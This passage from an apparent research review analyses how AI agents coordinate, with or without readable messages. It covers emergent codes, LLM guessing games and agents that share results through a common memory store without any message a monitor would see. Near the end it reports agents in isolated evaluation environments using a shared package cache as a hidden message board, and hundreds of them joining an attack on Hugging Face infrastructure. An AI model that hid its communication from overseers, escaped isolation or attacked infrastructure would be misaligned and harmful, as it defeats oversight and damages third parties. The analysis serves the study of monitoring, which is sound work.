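The other set consisted of photographs of people, animals and round objects. Accuracy was about 95%, and the algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per sender. But senders did not use similar messages for similar photographs, and one sender's rules each used a string of symbols for a single idea, such as skateboarding. These agents communicated far more successfully than those describing shapes, but their language was harder to break down into parts.

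ASRD does not condition on what agents could see of one another, and in these games they could see nothing. In a situated game, it would have the weaknesses of any dictionary. If we grouped the scout's episodes by goal, the algorithm would find the same rules for the message code and the duplicate code. It would discard the movement code's constant message at step 4. It would find no rule for the combined code, because both symbols occur in both groups, but it could find one if we added "goal on the same side as the step" to the list of attributes.

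Vanderplaetse and colleagues also discarded messages that made up less than 15% of those a sender used for a given combination of shapes. This is a sensible way to remove noise from a referential game, but in a situated game it could remove the messages an agent sends on the rare occasions when its partner can't see it.

The foraging study by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues went in the opposite direction, training a decoder to predict facts from messages. The researchers joined all the messages an agent sent in an episode, each one of four symbols, into a string. They trained a logistic regression on 3,500 of these strings and tested it on 1,500. In the game where agents had to choose the more valuable item, the decoder predicted the items' values and positions better than chance. In a second game, two items appeared at different times while the agents could not move, and the agents then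 had to collect them in order of appearance. The agents succeeded 97.5% of the time, and the decoder predicted when and where the items had appeared.

This is evidence of positive signalling, and the agents' invisibility rules out the most obvious competing explanation for their success. But the decoder did not condition on the sender's position or path. In the second game, the agents started on opposite sides, and each item appeared within sight of at least one of them. An item's position was therefore related to the position of the agent that saw it. A message meaning "I started on the left" would help the decoder locate the item even if the sender never mentioned items. To test whether the message added anything, one could predict the item's position from the message and the sender's path together, then compare this with a prediction from the path alone.

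Messages in that game got through only when the agents were on neighbouring squares, so the receiver could infer from any message that its invisible partner was next to it, whichever symbol the partner had chosen. This information is implicit and would not appear in a dictionary of symbols.

Different senders may also need different dictionaries. Two agents that had trained only with each other scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 means identical messages in the same situations, so pooling their messages would have obscured both codes. Three agents trained in changing pairs scored 0.53, and two agents that also trained with copies of themselves scored 0.60.

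### Language models that coordinate without messages

When agents write in English, people can read their messages without first working out what each symbol means. But language models can coordinate without any conversation, so their messages may not explain how they coordinate.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured coordination from behaviour alone. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, trying to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not send messages, see each other's guesses or find out how many agents were playing. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents must guess differently from one another to hit any other target.

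Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the instructions for the game. In the second, each also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who volunteers as a coding mentor. In the third, agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement those guesses.

The feedback is a visible effect of everyone's guesses, so it can carry implicit information, although it doesn't show who guessed what. It is also a common cause, like the evader that made independent pursuers appear to coordinate. Riedl used several controls to account for this common cause. One swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. Another shuffled blocks of rounds, which breaks longer-term patterns. A third compared the groups with simulated agents that adjusted their guesses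 mechanically and ignored each other.

| | Instructions only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Synergy left after removing what the simulated agents would do | Not significant | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.025) |

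Synergy in the first row means that two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither does alone. The last row comes from a stricter version of the analysis, which sorted guesses into three categories instead of two. Agents in the third condition also settled into more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

This is good evidence that the instruction changed how the agents' guesses fitted together. The evidence that groups coordinate without the instruction is much weaker, because it did not hold under the strictest control. On another of Riedl's measures, only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance would normally produce. However, a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. The three conditions also had similar success rates, so better coordination by these measures did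 not clearly make groups better at the task. Synergy predicted success only in groups that also had a lot of redundancy, which Riedl interprets as alignment on a shared goal.

The agents did produce text that sounds like coordination. In the third condition, one explained that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". This may be a fair account of how the agent chose its guess, but it could not have informed the other agents because they never saw it.

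In a more recent experiment, agents passed on exact information without knowing that other agents were present. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and one shared store for intermediate results. The prompts described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of the numbers needed for a single calculation.

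In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sums of two numbers but knew only one of them. It worked out that number's digit sum, 34, and saved it in a store under the name used in the task. The agent with the other number saved 39. When each checked the store again, it found an entry it had not written, read it, and submitted the correct product, 1326.

The researchers tested the role of the store by giving each agent a private one and leaving everything else the same. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents got the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs with a shared store, and in none with private stores. This is a strong control because it removes the connection between the agents without changing their instructions.

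They also removed a request to "check your workspace again before submitting". GPT-6 Astra agents had read each other's entries in all 50 runs, but without this request they did so in only one. The request doesn't mention communication, but it led agents to read each other's entries because they had first looked at the store before their partners had written anything.

This is implicit communication by the channel criterion because saving a number changes the environment, and someone monitoring these agents for messages would have found none. The agents also had an ordinary reason to save the number, so at least at first it is a cue rather than a signal.

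An agent can also read an entry without using it. In the same run, the other two agents happened to save their answers to different problems under the same name. One of them read the other's 77, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own correct answer of 52. A log of who read what would record this as information passing between agents, just like the useful exchange.

Agents can also turn such a store into a real message channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluation environments meant to be isolated discovered each other through a shared cache of software packages and began to use part of it as a message board. The research organisation METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

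### Reading only the messages

A reader with a complete log of a team's messages, but no record of what the agents did or saw, can say what the messages state, promise or request if they are in English. If the agents invented the code, the reader can find symbols that recur or occur together, but can't connect them with anything without a record of the senders' observations. With that record, the reader can establish positive signalling and say what an outsider could have learned from the channel.

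A message log doesn't show whether the receiver already knew the information in a message, or whether it acted on the message. Readable text makes it easier to assume that a message informed the receiver or affected its actions, because a sentence like "I'll take the left corridor" has a clear meaning in English even if the other agent is watching the corridor and never reads the message. Agents may still be communicating when the channel is quiet or looks random.

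Unreadable messages between language models can be equally misleading. Zhang and Emu tested whether the numerical states that one model passed to another revealed if the sender's own answer was correct, which is a separate question from whether the receiver used them. On the word problems, the content of the states helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's accuracy by an estimated 2.29 percentage points, a figure based on only 60 problems.

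Messages alone can be enough to show what they mean when agents cannot observe each other or each other's effects. If the partner can't see the scout, the movement code and the combined code don't give it enough information, so a team that succeeds must be using the message code or the duplicate code, and the dictionary is correct for both. However, the receiver must also have no other information about the matter, which rules out cases like the binning strategy.

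Some experiments with language models come close to meeting this condition. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites a study of a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Letting the players broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. The players choose at the same moment, so they can learn what the others are about to do only from that word.

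Messages can also matter a great deal in richer environments. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), researchers removed communication, memory or reasoning from teams of agents built on two models, Gemini and Gemma. Removing communication reduced coordination the most for both. The content of the messages may explain why. About 39% of Gemini's messages proposed a joint target and 41% told a teammate what to do, compared with about 31% for each in Gemma's. Together, these results are good evidence that the agents coordinated partly through what the messages said, though swapping in messages from other episodes would test this more directly.

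Even a one-word message can lose its value once agents see how the sender behaves. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* added a player that always announced cooperation and then defected. One such player was enough to end group-wide cooperation, although a substantial fraction of the others kept cooperating after detecting the betrayal.
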